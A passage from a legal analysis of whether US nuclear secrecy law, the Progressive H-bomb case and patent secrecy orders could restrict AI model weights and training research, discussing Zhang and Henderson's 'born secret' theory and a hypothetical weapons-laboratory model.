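No appeals court has settled the question. Judges often prefer a narrower reading of a statute when the broad one would raise a serious constitutional problem, as a ban on discussing one's own discoveries certainly would. A court might therefore reject the broad reading, even though the department's rules treat it as settled.

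### How private researchers have met the rule

The government has usually controlled private nuclear work by asking for cooperation. In March 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission asked *Scientific American* to cut parts of the physicist Hans Bethe's article on the hydrogen bomb. The magazine removed several sentences and destroyed 3,000 copies it had already printed. In the 1960s four companies with permits for access to secret information were doing private research on enriching uranium with gas centrifuges. The Commission asked them to stop, and all four agreed.

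The Commission had more difficulty with KMS Industries of Michigan, which from the late 1960s paid for research on producing fusion energy by firing lasers at small pellets of fuel. Some of the physics overlaps with that of hydrogen bombs, so the Commission considered the work to be Restricted Data. KMS's leading scientist, Keith Brueckner, had also been a government consultant with access to secrets, so it was difficult to say how far his ideas were independent of them. The Commission eventually let the company continue at its own expense under government security rules. A company can more easily defend its work as independent if nobody involved has had access to the official secrets. An AI company that hired the example project's engineers would, like KMS, have difficulty showing that its ideas were its own.

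In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed an atomic bomb on paper from public sources. He wanted to show that the government needed stronger safeguards on plutonium because even a below-average physics student could design a bomb. According to Zhang and Henderson's *AI “Born Secret”?*, the government classified his work and made it illegal to distribute.

That account probably makes the government's action sound more formal than it was. The government never prosecuted Phillips or sued him (the only such lawsuit came three years later), and in 1978 he published a book about the affair. On the born secret reading, officials would not have needed to issue an order. If the paper contained Restricted Data, it had been secret since Phillips wrote it, and they only had to tell him so. His case is therefore good evidence of how far officials thought the Act reached, but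 not of whether a court would have agreed.

The clearest case of formal classification is SILEX (Separation of Isotopes by Laser Excitation), a uranium enrichment method that an Australian company developed. On 26 June 2001 the US Secretary of Energy determined that certain privately generated information about SILEX was Restricted Data. Quist describes this as the first classification of private information under rules the Department of Energy issued in 1998. Those rules let only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary make such a decision, personally and in writing. *Privately generated restricted data* (2013), in the Code of Federal Regulations, also requires the department to publish a notice that protects both national security and the private party's interests.

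Even SILEX may not have been secret from its first day. The procedures Quist describes allow open research on new ways of separating isotopes until the work shows a "reasonable potential" for producing practical quantities of special nuclear material, so the information becomes classified only at what Quist calls "adolescence". The company also had commercial reasons to cooperate, because it wanted to use the process in the United States and would need government approval. An academic or activist with nothing to sell might have been much less willing.

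### General training techniques

Suppose the example project's engineers find a way to train a model at half the usual cost. The Act doesn't cover the method, because it is not data concerning atomic weapons, special nuclear material or nuclear energy. That holds even though the Department of Energy runs the laboratory and the same building houses weapons research. Officials could still classify the method under the executive order if it met the order's conditions.

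The method itself would not be Restricted Data, even if the laboratory used it to train a model that simulates warheads. A government lawyer might argue otherwise, because "design" includes research data pertinent to weapon plans. But that reading would also cover calculus, since weapon designers use it, and the department's presumption that mathematics is open counts against it. A record showing *how* the laboratory applied the method to a particular warhead could well be Restricted Data, because it might reveal something about the warhead.

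### Could open weights be born secret?

Zhang and Henderson of Princeton argue that the Atomic Energy Act could already apply to a company's model that learned enough from public sources to explain how to build a nuclear weapon. They start from the born secret reading, under which information can be restricted even if no government scientist was involved. They add that a new combination of public facts can be Restricted Data, as the government argued in its case against *The Progressive*. A model's answer that contains such information may be an unlawful communication.

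They also suggest that if someone can retrieve nuclear information from published weights, the model, or perhaps only the weights responsible for that information, may be born secret from the moment training encoded it. A company that keeps its weights private can filter the model's answers, so they suggest that perhaps only an answer that gets past the filter would be secret.

The department's rules support the first part of this argument. They define information as facts, data or knowledge, "as opposed to the medium in which it is contained", and classified matter as anything in physical or electronic form that "contains or reveals" classified information. Strictly speaking, the weights would be classified matter and the weapon design inside them would be Restricted Data. The file would qualify if it reveals the design when someone runs it and asks, even if nobody has found which numbers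 hold the design.

The distinction between open and closed models is less convincing. If an open model contains Restricted Data, an identical closed model does too. A filter limits who receives the information but doesn't remove it from the weights, just as locking a secret document in a safe doesn't make it any less secret. However, publishing the weights communicates the data to everyone, while a well-filtered service might not communicate it at all.

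This makes Zhang and Henderson's theory apply more broadly than they suggest. Even a company that kept its model private would have Restricted Data on its servers, and most of its engineers would have no clearance to see it. A judge would be reluctant to read a 1954 law as making an ordinary data centre a store of nuclear secrets.

Containing a design is also different from being able to work one out. If a model memorised a leaked document and repeats it on request, its weights contain that document in any ordinary sense. Another model might have learned only textbook physics but be able to produce a design after weeks of work with an expert. Before that work, neither the model's weights nor the expert's brain would contain the design, so the Restricted Data would come into existence when the model wrote the answer.

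Zhang and Henderson raise a version of this problem for AI systems that could reconstruct nuclear secrets by doing their own research with tools. They ask officials to evaluate such systems but don't settle when the secret would come into existence. A sensible test would be how much the user has to contribute. The case for calling the weights classified matter is strong if one simple question produces an accurate design, and very weak if the user has to supply most of the expertise.

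The department's rules weigh against classifying model answers that only repeat what any good library holds, because doing so would make the classification system less credible. But leaks don't declassify Restricted Data, so a model trained on a leaked document could contain some, even if its developer used only public web pages.

For a privately built model, the Department of Energy's rules also require the Secretary or Deputy Secretary to decide in writing whether the model is secret. A company could reasonably argue that its model has no secret status until they do. This protection comes from the department's rules, not from the Act. *Zero-Based Regulating*, a direct final rule the department issued in May 2026, would add conditional expiry dates to a group of regulations that includes these rules. If the department let them lapse, the Act's wider language would remain.

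#### Would the developer have committed a crime?

Even if the weights held Restricted Data, prosecutors would have to prove the developer's state of mind. Zhang and Henderson suggest that companies have provided some of this proof by warning about their own products. In October 2024, for example, Anthropic wrote that models were substantially closer to posing real chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Zhang and Henderson also note that the judge in the 1979 case largely inferred the publisher's reason to believe from the danger of the information.

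A general warning seems like weak evidence. The Act requires reason to believe that the data "*will* be utilized" to injure the United States or help a foreign nation, and a company can worry about future models without knowing that this one contains a workable design. The 1979 judge's inference doesn't bind other courts. Prosecutors would have a much better case if the company published the weights after government testers told it that the model gave accurate secret designs.

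But a company can't easily find this out alone. Its own engineers may not recognise a correct design, and people who could recognise one are not supposed to confirm suspected secrets in public sources. Prosecuting companies over their own warnings would also discourage testing, since a developer that never tested its model could claim ignorance. Zhang and Henderson therefore want the government to publish clear thresholds and give smaller developers a regular way to have their models evaluated, instead of relying on private conversations with a few large companies. Thresholds and evaluations would be useful whether or not their legal theory is right, because they would warn a developer while the weights were still private.

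Zhang and Henderson's argument is strongest in the narrow case where a developer knows that its open weights readily produce accurate weapon designs that aren't already public. It gives the government little power over frontier models in general. They also wonder whether restricting information would still be the right approach once ordinary people had access to such models. Controls on later steps, such as obtaining nuclear material, may matter more. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, told senators in 1945 that obtaining the uranium or plutonium had been harder than building the bomb from it.

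### A model trained at a weapons laboratory

The government would have a much stronger legal case for secrecy if its own laboratory trained the model on Restricted Data. Suppose the example project trains its model on decades of secret weapon designs and test results to help scientists maintain the nuclear stockpile. The data are already restricted, everyone involved has a clearance, and the government is not restricting a private person's independent discovery.

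Even so, the department's rules would make the weights secret only if they contained or revealed Restricted Data, not merely because of where they came from. A model trained on one secret document among billions of public ones might reveal nothing about it. But the laboratory's staff must submit anything that might contain Restricted Data for review. A careful reviewer could not rule out that some question would extract a design, so they would almost certainly mark the weights as restricted.

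This would give the department stronger secrecy than the executive order does. The model would have no automatic declassification date, and a future president could not declassify it just by rewriting the order. The department could also refuse a Freedom of Information Act request under Exemption 3, because courts have accepted that the exemption covers the Atomic Energy Act. It would no longer have to rely on the executive order's definition of damage to national security.

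#### Can the nuclear part be separated?

As with other classified documents, officials can mark which parts of a document contain Restricted Data, and specially trained staff may then remove those parts.

Weights can't be divided like this, because training spreads what a model learns across many numbers, most of which also help it with other tasks. Zhang and Henderson's suggestion that only the weights attributable to nuclear information might be secret would be hard to apply for the same reason. Researchers can make a model "forget" a subject, but further training can often restore some of the knowledge. If Restricted Data is mixed into the only copy of the weights, officials could probably withhold the whole file, including everything the model learned about chemistry or medicine.

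The laboratory could avoid the problem by training a general model on unclassified data, then training a copy of it on the weapon designs. Alternatively, it could leave the general model unchanged and keep the secret documents in a separate database that the model searches. Only the copy or the database would contain Restricted Data. The department would have no basis in the Atomic Energy Act for withholding the general model, though it might still classify the model under the executive order.

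Officials therefore have some control over how much becomes secret. They might mix in a little weapons data at the start of training so that nobody could demand the model. Doing this to block requests would violate at least the spirit of the department's rules, which repeat the executive order's bans on classifying information for improper reasons. But the motive would be hard to prove, because staff could honestly say that a model trained on all the data together performs better. A company that requested the weights also could not force the department to train a version without the weapons data, since the Freedom of Information Act doesn't require agencies to create new records.

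However, mixing nuclear weapons data into the model would protect only that model's file. The Atomic Energy Act would still not cover the project's general training techniques, and a company could use them to build an equally good model that contains no nuclear secrets.

### What Congress would have to change

The Department of Energy could not simply declare frontier AI to be Restricted Data. The definition covers only nuclear subjects, and section 146 of the Act bars the department from restricting information except as the Act or another law allows. Mark and Scher also cite the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear authority from Congress before an agency makes a decision of great economic or political importance. Imposing secrecy on a whole industry's research would surely be such a decision.

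Congress could give AI its own category by amending the Act or passing a similar one, as some proposals for classifying AI research would require. It would first have to define what the category covers. The nuclear definition works fairly well because it is tied to a few materials and a distinctive kind of weapon. A definition such as "all data concerning the training of frontier models" would cover university courses, published papers and the daily work of several large companies. A definition based on dangerous abilities, such as designing biological weapons, would be narrower. But developers often learn what a model can do only after training it, so they might not know during training whether their notes were secret.

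Congress would also have to state, more clearly than it did in 1946, whether the category covered private work. A law limited to models that the government builds or pays for would mostly repeat the executive order, but with stronger penalties, and the President could not undo it. A law that covered everyone would have far more effect, but it would face First Amendment objections to prior restraint and might require large payments to companies that could no longer use their own methods. In 1946 the government already controlled most of the people and materials involved in nuclear work, whereas private companies control most of those involved in AI.

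The "adolescence" rule for separating isotopes might be a better model than secrecy from birth. Researchers could work openly until an AI system showed a specified dangerous ability, and restrictions would begin then. With uranium enrichment, officials usually have time to step in because turning a promising experiment into a working plant is slow and expensive. But an AI developer could publish the weights the day training finished, so Congress would also have to require testing before release.

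## The Progressive case

In March 1979 a federal judge stopped *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Madison, Wisconsin, from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. The article was based on public sources and interviews, not secret documents. The case is the closest American courts have come to deciding whether the government can silence someone who works out a nuclear secret independently, but the government dropped the case six months later, before an appeals court could rule.

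### The test for a prior restraint

The modern rule against prior restraints comes from *Near v. Minnesota*, a 1931 U.S. Supreme Court decision. A Minnesota law let judges shut down any "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" newspaper, and a state court had used it against a paper whose nine issues mostly accused public officials of misconduct. To start again, the publisher would have had to convince a judge that the new paper was acceptable. The Supreme Court considered this censorship and struck down the law. Officials who thought the paper had lied about them could still sue for libel after publication.

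The Court also named a few exceptions. It wrote that no one would question that a government at war might prevent publication of the sailing dates of troopships or the number and location of troops. None of the exceptions applied to the Minnesota paper, so the Court did not need them to decide the case.

Forty years later the Nixon administration tried to stop *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* from publishing the Pentagon Papers. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *New York Times Co. v. United States* (1971), the justices ruled for the newspapers four days after hearing the case. Their joint opinion is only three paragraphs long. It states that the government carries a "heavy burden" when it asks for a prior restraint and had not met it, but not what would meet it. The six justices in the majority each wrote separately, and they disagreed about that:

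| Justices | When a court could stop publication |
|---|---|
| Black and Douglas | Practically never |
| Brennan | Only on proof that publication must "inevitably, directly, and immediately" cause something like the loss of a troopship at sea |
| Stewart and White | Only if disclosure will "surely" cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the nation or its people |
| Marshall | Not when Congress has declined to forbid the publication |

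The test that Mark and Scher expect courts to apply to AI research therefore comes from Stewart's opinion, which only White joined. It is demanding. Stewart was convinced that officials were right to want some of the documents kept secret, but he voted against them because he could not say that publication would surely cause the damage.

White added that the government had failed "at least in the absence of express and appropriately limited congressional authorization", which suggests a suitable statute might have changed his vote. Marshall listed the Atomic Energy Act among the laws Congress had already passed to punish disclosures. Brennan assumed for the sake of argument that modern weapons might justify suppressing, even in peacetime, information that would set off a nuclear holocaust. Government lawyers could use all three remarks in a case about a bomb design.

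### How Morland found the design

Howard Morland was a freelance writer who wanted the United States to give up its nuclear weapons. In 1978 he was lecturing to activists who opposed nuclear power, and he thought a model warhead that opened like a book would draw their attention to the bomb. He needed to know what to put inside it. As Morland (2005) later told a law school symposium, he asked a physics seminar in Alabama whether anyone knew the secret of the hydrogen bomb. A student from Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where a federal plant makes bomb components, gave him a partial answer.

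Morland then looked up the hydrogen bomb in two encyclopaedias, but their drawings showed quite different devices. He interviewed five prominent scientists, but each either did not know the secret or would not help. That spring *The Progressive* unexpectedly hired him to take the public tours of the factories that made the bomb's parts, with a travel allowance of $500. He saw six of the seven factories and learned a great deal about them, but not what they made.

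In November Morland showed one of the encyclopaedia drawings to a veteran of the Manhattan Project at Los Alamos and asked him to add some detail. The man mentioned something the drawing left out, and Morland saw how to combine the two drawings. By December he had a diagram he thought was ready to publish.

By his own account, Morland used no secret documents, but he relied on more than library research. A student from a weapons town and a retired weapons scientist each gave him a hint, and the scientist's was probably decisive. An engineer from the example project could help a reporter in the same way, without the reporter realising that the engineer had revealed a secret.

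### The demand and the rival affidavits

The government could act before publication only because the magazine showed it the article. Samuel Day, the managing editor, sent Morland's drawings to George Rathjens, an MIT professor who had challenged his students for years to work out the secret. Rathjens passed them to Washington. Day then sent the Department of Energy the whole article and asked it to check the technical details.

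The dates in this paragraph come from the judge's findings in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (Warren, 1979). The department received the article on 27 February, and two senior officials concluded that a significant part of it was Restricted Data. On 1 March the department's top lawyer telephoned Day and the editor, Erwin Knoll, and asked them not to publish. An assistant secretary met them the next day, objected only to the secret technical parts, and offered to help rewrite them. On 7 March the magazine's lawyer replied that it would publish unless the government promptly got a court order. The government sued on 8 March, and on 9 March Judge Robert Warren, who had taken over after another judge stepped aside, issued a temporary restraining order.

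Each side then filed sworn statements from experts. Secretary of State Cyrus Vance and Secretary of Defense Harold Brown warned that publication would help hydrogen bombs spread to more countries. Hans Bethe, a leading nuclear physicist, wrote that the article's design did not appear in the public literature and that he did not believe scientists outside the weapons programme knew it. Another government witness judged that a significant amount of the article was properly classified, according to extracts the magazine printed as *The United States vs. The Progressive*.

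The defence replied that any diligent researcher could find the same information. One of its experts, the physicist Theodore Postol, drew on Bethe's own article about the hydrogen bomb, which the Atomic Energy Commission had asked *Scientific American* to cut in 1950.

Warren considered appointing his own panel of experts but thought it would only add more opinions. He therefore decided a difficult question of physics from written statements and lawyers' arguments, without a trial.

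The secrecy rules also made it hard for the defendants to follow their own case. Morland and the editors chose not to seek security clearances, so their lawyers could not show them the secret filings. In one of these, the defence lawyer Earl Munson listed the three ideas in the article that he thought the government objected to. The department's classification specialist replied the next day with a slightly different list. Morland did not see either list until September, although he had been under a court order about those ideas since March.

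On 26 March, the magazine's deadline for its May issue, Warren offered both sides a last chance to settle. A panel of two weapons scientists, two media representatives and a lawyer or retired judge would try to agree on cuts within ten days. The Federation of American Scientists had suggested settling out of court and had urged the magazine to consider the harm it might do to arms control and press freedom. The two sides did not reach a deal, and Warren issued a preliminary injunction to last until a trial.

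Warren's order lasted almost six months. Lower courts had restrained the *Times* and the *Post* in 1971, but only for about two weeks. The newspaper report *Judge, in landmark decision, bars article on H-bomb* therefore exaggerated slightly when it called Warren's order the first time an American court had in effect censored the press.

### How Warren justified the injunction

Warren accepted that courts should be very sceptical of any request for prior restraint. According to The Progressive, the magazine conceded that press freedom is not absolute, but argued that its article would not cause immediate, direct and irreparable harm. The two sides therefore largely agreed on the test but disputed whether the government had met it. Warren's answer depended on four premises.

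#### The Act covers publishing

Warren was convinced that the Act's ban on communicating, transmitting or disclosing Restricted Data covers printing it in a magazine, and he did not find the Act vague or too broad.

However, the provision does not contain the word "publish". Justice Douglas pointed out in the Pentagon Papers case that Congress used that word in some sections of the Espionage Act but not in others, and concluded that a ban on "communicating" secrets did not apply to the press. The same argument would apply here. The government could reply that "disclose" is a broader word, and that it would be absurd to let a magazine tell every foreign government something that a citizen may not tell one of them. The government seems to be right on this point.

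The government had more trouble showing that the magazine had "reason to believe" harm would follow, as the Act also requires. Knoll swore he was "totally convinced" that the article would benefit the United States by proving that secrecy was not keeping the country safe. Warren found that the defendants had reason to believe it would do harm. The government could point out that its officials had explained the danger to Knoll and Day in person, but physicists had told the magazine that the article was harmless. If a warning from officials is enough, the government can meet this requirement in every case by warning the publisher.

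#### Public facts can add up to a secret

Warren agreed that parts of the article were already public, but he concluded that it also contained concepts vital to the bomb that he could not find in public sources. He also concluded that no public source correctly described the type of design the United States used. He thought Morland had needed skill to ask the right questions and pick out the relevant facts, so the article would give readers something that the scattered sources would not.

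He gave the example of French physicists working on nuclear chain reactions in the late 1930s, who left a basic step out of their equation without anyone noticing for about a year. An idea that seems obvious once explained can still take experts a long time to find.

The obvious objection is that if Morland, a freelance writer with no expertise and a small travel budget, could assemble the design in less than a year, a foreign government with trained physicists surely could too. Warren's own examples partly support this. He mentioned that the British physicist G. I. Taylor had calculated the power of the first atomic explosion from a photograph in *Life* magazine, which suggests that secrecy does little to stop capable people.

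The government's best reply was that only five countries had hydrogen bombs 26 years after the first American one. Something was evidently slowing other countries down, but it might have been the need for large factories and specialised staff, which the article could not supply.

There is also a problem of fairness. Goodale (1979) observed in *'Born Classified'*, a column published three days before the hearing, that the government did not need to show a leak. A writer who combines public facts may have no way of knowing that the result is secret. Morland and his editors knew what the government thought only because they had asked.

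#### The Pentagon Papers were different

Warren gave three reasons why the newspapers' victory in 1971 did not protect *The Progressive*. The Pentagon Papers described events that were between three and twenty years old. The government had not convincingly explained why publishing them would harm national security rather than just cause embarrassment. And a specific statute applied this time.

The second reason is factually wrong. White and Stewart refused the injunction even though White was confident that publication would do "substantial damage to public interests" and Stewart expected some harm too. A judge who follows them must require more than serious harm to grant one.

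The statute is a much better reason to think the Supreme Court might have upheld the injunction. In 1971, White and Marshall had both stressed that Congress had not authorised injunctions against the newspapers, and the Atomic Energy Act does authorise them. If both had accepted the Act as sufficient, they and the three dissenters would have made a majority. Black and Douglas, the firmest opponents of prior restraint, had also left the Court by 1979. Unsurprisingly, much of the press thought this was a terrible case to take to the Supreme Court, as Warren noted.

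The magazine could still reply that White wanted the authorisation to be "appropriately limited", and that a law covering "all data" on three large subjects hardly meets that condition. Congress also cannot reduce First Amendment protection by statute.

Warren relied on the statute, but he added in his formal conclusions that the harm would justify an injunction even if Congress had never authorised one, citing Stewart's opinion and *Near*. That conclusion is the most important part of the ruling for technologies that have no equivalent of the Atomic Energy Act.

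#### A wrong refusal is worse than a wrong injunction

Warren then compared the two mistakes he could make and found a "disparity of risk". Wrongly stopping the article would seriously infringe the freedom of the press, but that could be corrected later, while wrongly allowing it "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". He also thought the magazine would lose little, since readers could debate nuclear policy without knowing how to build a bomb.

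This argument nearly leaves out probability, because if the disaster is large enough, almost any chance of it outweighs the loss of an article. Warren did not think the chance was high. He wrote that the article was "probably not" a do-it-yourself guide, that a country would also need a large industry and many skilled people, and that the article "could possibly" help a medium-sized nation move faster. Brennan had written in 1971 that a court may not stop the press because something "could" or "might" happen, and Stewart had required near certainty. Warren's formal findings state that the damage *will* be direct and immediate, but his reasoning supports only a weaker claim.

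The government replied that other countries might eventually build the bomb without help, but that a delay of several years can matter enormously. Warren thought Germany might have gained much more from its V-1 and V-2 weapons in the Second World War if it had got them working sooner. The value of delay is a good reason to think publication would do harm, but a weaker reason to call the harm "immediate", because even a country that saved several years would need several more to build anything.

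Knoll and Morland also disagreed that the technical details were irrelevant to public debate. They were arguing that nuclear secrecy did not work, which is difficult to prove without revealing a secret.

### Two reports on a library shelf

In May a researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union, which supported the magazine, found a 1956 weapons report, UCRL-4725, on an open shelf in the Los Alamos laboratory's library. Officials had declassified it and another report, UCRL-5280, by mistake, and both had been available to the public for several years. The government had described three concepts as the essential secret of the hydrogen bomb: separate stages, compression and radiation coupling. It agreed that UCRL-5280 revealed all three.

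The defendants asked the judge to lift the injunction. They argued that the government could not suppress information it had itself put on a public shelf, and that recent articles in the *Milwaukee Sentinel* and *Fusion* magazine had also revealed the secret.

In a second opinion, dated 15 June, Warren (1979) refused. He dismissed the newspaper and magazine articles as speculation that touched only vaguely on the three key ideas, whereas Morland's article explained them all together. He held that accidentally declassifying the library reports had not put them in the public domain, especially since officials had removed them once they discovered the error. He could not tell whether foreign scientists or spies had read them.

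This decision is harder to defend than the first. The government was supposed to carry a heavy burden, so uncertainty about whether foreign governments already had the secret should have counted against it. Warren also relied on *Alfred A. Knopf v. Colby* (1975), a case about Marchetti's book on the CIA, which held that classified information is not public until someone has officially disclosed it. That rule makes sense for a former insider like Marchetti, whose word can confirm a rumour, but Morland had no inside knowledge.

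The lawsuit itself did more to confirm the design. By fighting so hard to stop the article, the government revealed that it was at least roughly right. The case also showed Morland where to look for mistakes. When he heard that errors in his article had become an issue in the case, he began a list of corrections. An anonymous person at the Naval Research Laboratory mailed him a newspaper clipping with a more accurate diagram, and he found another correction in UCRL-4725. By the autumn he understood the bomb better than he had when the judge blocked publication.

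### Hansen's letter and the government's withdrawal

The magazine appealed to the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Wisconsin, which heard arguments in September. By then Charles Hansen, a Californian computer programmer with an interest in nuclear weapons, had written an open letter to Senator Charles Percy of Illinois. It included his own guesses about how the hydrogen bomb worked and a rough drawing. Hansen sent copies to newspapers, and on 16 September the *Madison Press Connection*, a small daily in the magazine's home city, printed the letter.

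The government then announced that it was dropping the case because the secret was out. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit dismissed the appeal on 1 October (*United States v. Progressive, Inc*, 1979). *The Progressive* printed Morland's article unaltered in its November issue and a full page of his corrections a month later. Several of the ideas the government had fought to suppress turned out to be wrong.

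Hansen's letter was an odd reason for the government to drop its case. According to Morland, the letter described the central idea only vaguely and contained several obvious errors, including features that would have stopped the bomb from working. In June the government had argued that one of its own reports, which revealed all three concepts, had not let the secret out. It is hard to see how a less accurate letter could have done so.

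Morland thinks the government was looking for an excuse to withdraw. That is plausible, though he is hardly neutral. Withdrawing clearly helped the government, because an appeals court ruling for the magazine might have permanently damaged the born secret rule. By leaving before the court ruled, the government kept both the statute and a favourable opinion from Warren.

A less cynical explanation is that the injunction had become useless. It bound only the magazine, its staff and Morland, so the government would have had to sue every newspaper that wanted to print something similar.

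### What the ruling is worth

The case is a much weaker precedent than its fame suggests. Warren decided only that the government was likely to win. His ruling does not bind other judges, the appeals court never reviewed it, and no higher court has ruled on the born secret rule.

Views of the case differ widely. Parker (2009) writes in *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)* that Warren's opinion continues to provide precedent for later classification decisions. Lawyers can cite the opinion and a judge may find it persuasive, but it is precedent only in a loose sense, because a judge who disagrees can ignore it.

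*Born Secret* (DeVolpi, Marsh and colleagues, 1981) describes the lawsuit as an unprecedented attempt to block publication of a design that a journalist had collected from unclassified material. Postol co-wrote the book, so it is partly the defence's account of its own case. He and his three co-authors also gave the unclassified court file to a library, so readers can check much of the argument. *Restricted Data* (2021), by the historian Alex Wellerstein, places Morland in a wider movement of people who hunted for nuclear secrets to discredit secrecy.

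In a later essay, Morland recalls that early observers thought the government could not lose, but that its argument collapsed after six months. The government did fail to keep the article secret. But Morland had also hoped to have the Atomic Energy Act declared unconstitutional, and the government's withdrawal from the case prevented that ruling.

Defenders of the injunction can point out that Warren clearly disliked issuing it, delayed it to allow a settlement and applied it only to the technical passages. They can also argue that when several eminent witnesses predict the spread of hydrogen bombs, a judge should not risk assuming they are wrong. I think this describes what most judges would do in the first few weeks, but I find it less persuasive as a reason to keep the order in place after June.

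The Progressive case does not support the "high chance" of liability that Zhang and Henderson see for an AI model that reveals nuclear information combined from public sources. Judge Warren ruled only provisionally, on an injunction, and a criminal conviction would require proof beyond a reasonable doubt.

### An article about the example project

Suppose a reporter who has never worked for the government reads the forty published papers on training techniques, talks to researchers and works out which eleven techniques the example project combines, and in what order. She writes an article explaining the combination. The Department of Energy learns of the article and asks a judge to stop her magazine from publishing it.

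The government would lack its best argument from 1979, because the Atomic Energy Act does not cover general training methods. No other statute clearly authorises an injunction against a reporter who describes them. White noted in 1971 that Congress had chosen to protect defence secrets with criminal penalties, not injunctions. The department would have to rely on Warren's additional conclusion that sufficiently grave harm justifies an injunction without a statute. No appeals court has endorsed that conclusion, and White's and Marshall's opinions weigh against it.

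The department would then have to show that the harm was direct, immediate and irreparable. It could easily show that publication is irreversible.

Directness is much harder to show. For harm to follow, someone would have to read the article, obtain enough computing power and data, train a model with its method, and then use the model to hurt people or fail to control it. A hydrogen bomb also takes many steps to build, but it has only one purpose. Most users of a cheaper training method would make ordinary commercial products with it, and the department could not say which users would cause a disaster or how.

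The arguments on immediacy are more evenly balanced. A company that already owned a data centre might use the recipe within weeks, far sooner than any country could use Morland's article. But the test is how soon the *damage* would come, and a general claim that better AI will eventually be dangerous is the kind of conjecture that Brennan ruled out.

Warren also relied on a finding that the central concept was not public. A judge might not be able to make that finding about a training method when several companies are running similar experiments. Even if the finding were correct, a competitor might publish the same method a few months later.

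The government's best argument would be the disparity of risk. Some researchers believe that advanced AI could kill everyone, and a judge who reasoned as Warren did might decide that no article is worth even a small chance of that. Mark and Scher recognise that a scheme to classify AI research may depend on convincing a court that misaligned AI (AI whose goals differ from what people intended) meets the test for prior restraints. A judge who followed Stewart would want evidence about this particular recipe. The department might have some if its tests showed that models trained this way could reliably design a deadly virus and that models trained in other ways could not, but it should lose without evidence that specific.

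The government might still get much of what it wants before losing. Warren issued his first order one day after the government sued, and *The Progressive* held back the article for six months. Hydrogen bomb designs stay useful for decades, so six months made little difference to that secret. For a frontier model, six months could be most of its lead over competitors. Brennan thought that even a temporary order required full proof of harm, but judges are often reluctant to risk a catastrophe while they consider a case.

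The department would have to find out about the article before it was published. *The Progressive* sent its draft to the government and waited more than a week while officials decided what to do. A reporter who expected the government to try to block publication could put the recipe online without asking anyone, and a court order would then come too late to keep it secret.

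## Secrecy orders on patent applications

The government learned of Morland's article in time only because *The Progressive* sent it a draft. Patent applicants routinely send the government descriptions of their inventions. A patent lets its owner stop others from using an invention, usually until 20 years after the application. In return, the owner must explain the invention well enough for other specialists to reproduce it. The U.S. Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) normally publishes this explanation after 18 months. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, officials can read it first and issue a secrecy order, which withholds the patent and forbids disclosure of the invention.

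A secrecy order can cover an idea that a private inventor developed and paid for without government help. Officials could not classify the same idea under Executive Order 13526, because the government would not own or control it. Outside nuclear subjects, the Invention Secrecy Act therefore lets the government restrict private technology that it could not classify.

### From application to order

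The USPTO screens applications for security risks as they arrive. IPWatchdog's *Patent Examiners' Union Moves to Enjoin Trump from Barring Membership* describes an October 2025 court filing in which the union said that 25 of the office's nearly 9,000 examiners do this work, spending little more than two minutes on each of about 600,000 applications a year. The union had a reason to understate the task, because it wanted to show that national security is a minor part of the office's work. Still, the figures are plausible, since they come to about 800 hours a year per screener.

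The screeners compare applications with lists of sensitive technology, mainly one that the defence agencies supply (USPTO, *The Secrecy Order Program in the United States Patent & Trademark Office*, 1991). The lists have covered more than weapons. The Federation of American Scientists found that around 1971 agencies wanted to review solar cells more than 20% efficient. The current criteria are secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether they mention methods for training AI.

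The next step depends on whether the government has a property interest in the invention, for example because a federal agency paid for the research. If it does, the U.S. Code's *Secrecy of Certain Inventions and Filing Applications in Foreign Country* lets the agency with the interest demand a secrecy order whenever it thinks publication "might" harm national security.

For a private invention, the Commissioner for Patents first decides whether publication might harm national security. If so, the Commissioner lets the defence agencies, including the Department of Energy, read the application, and every reader signs a dated acknowledgment. If one of these agencies concludes that publication "would be detrimental to the national security", the Commissioner must issue a secrecy order. Officials call orders on private inventors "John Doe" orders.

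The change from "might" to "would" protects private inventors less than it seems to, because the test is only an agency's opinion. *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), a report by the House Committee on Government Operations, found that nobody above the agency reviewed that opinion and that agency heads had delegated the decision far down the ranks. The Act also doesn't define "detrimental", which the Federation of American Scientists considers a lower standard than the "damage" officials must expect before classifying something.

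The committee used paint to show how much the standard can vary. During the Second World War, a Navy paint let ships stay at sea for 18 months with almost no loss of speed. In 1950, a Navy lawyer thought a patent application for it would deserve a secrecy order. The Navy later developed another paint that could keep hulls free of barnacles for up to five years. It patented that type of paint without a secrecy order and advertised it to companies.

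USPTO's *Secrecy Orders* (2022) describes three types of order:

| Type | Main use | Disclosure allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unclassified technology under export controls | Widest use that does not lead to an unlawful export |
| 2 | Classified or classifiable information whose owner has a Defense Department security agreement | The same as for other classified information |
| 3 | Cases that fit neither of the other types, including sensitive inventions whose owner has no such agreement | None without the Commissioner's written consent, though a standard permit often relaxes this |

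The Defense Department takes its criteria for Type 1 orders from 10 U.S.C. 130, which covers only data the department itself holds. But in 1991 the USPTO acknowledged that the department was using the same procedures for all applications, including private ones.

### Living under an order

A secrecy order bars the inventor from disclosing the invention in any form, including in a journal or lecture. The inventor may not tell employees who didn't already know about the invention unless the order or a permit allows it. Anyone who knows of the order and wilfully discloses the invention faces up to two years in prison and a $10,000 fine. The USPTO can also treat the invention as abandoned, in which case the inventor loses the patent and any claim to compensation.

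Each order lasts a year, but the agency can have it renewed any number of times if it determines that the national interest still requires secrecy. Orders in effect during a war continue until a year after hostilities end, and those in effect during a national emergency declared by the President continue until six months after it ends.

President Truman's December 1950 declaration of emergency over Korea kept secrecy orders in force without yearly review until March 1979. Presidents have declared many emergencies since then, yet the USPTO still describes orders as lasting a year. The likely reason is that a 1976 law requires a president to specify which emergency powers a declaration activates. A president who named the Invention Secrecy Act could probably suspend the yearly reviews again.

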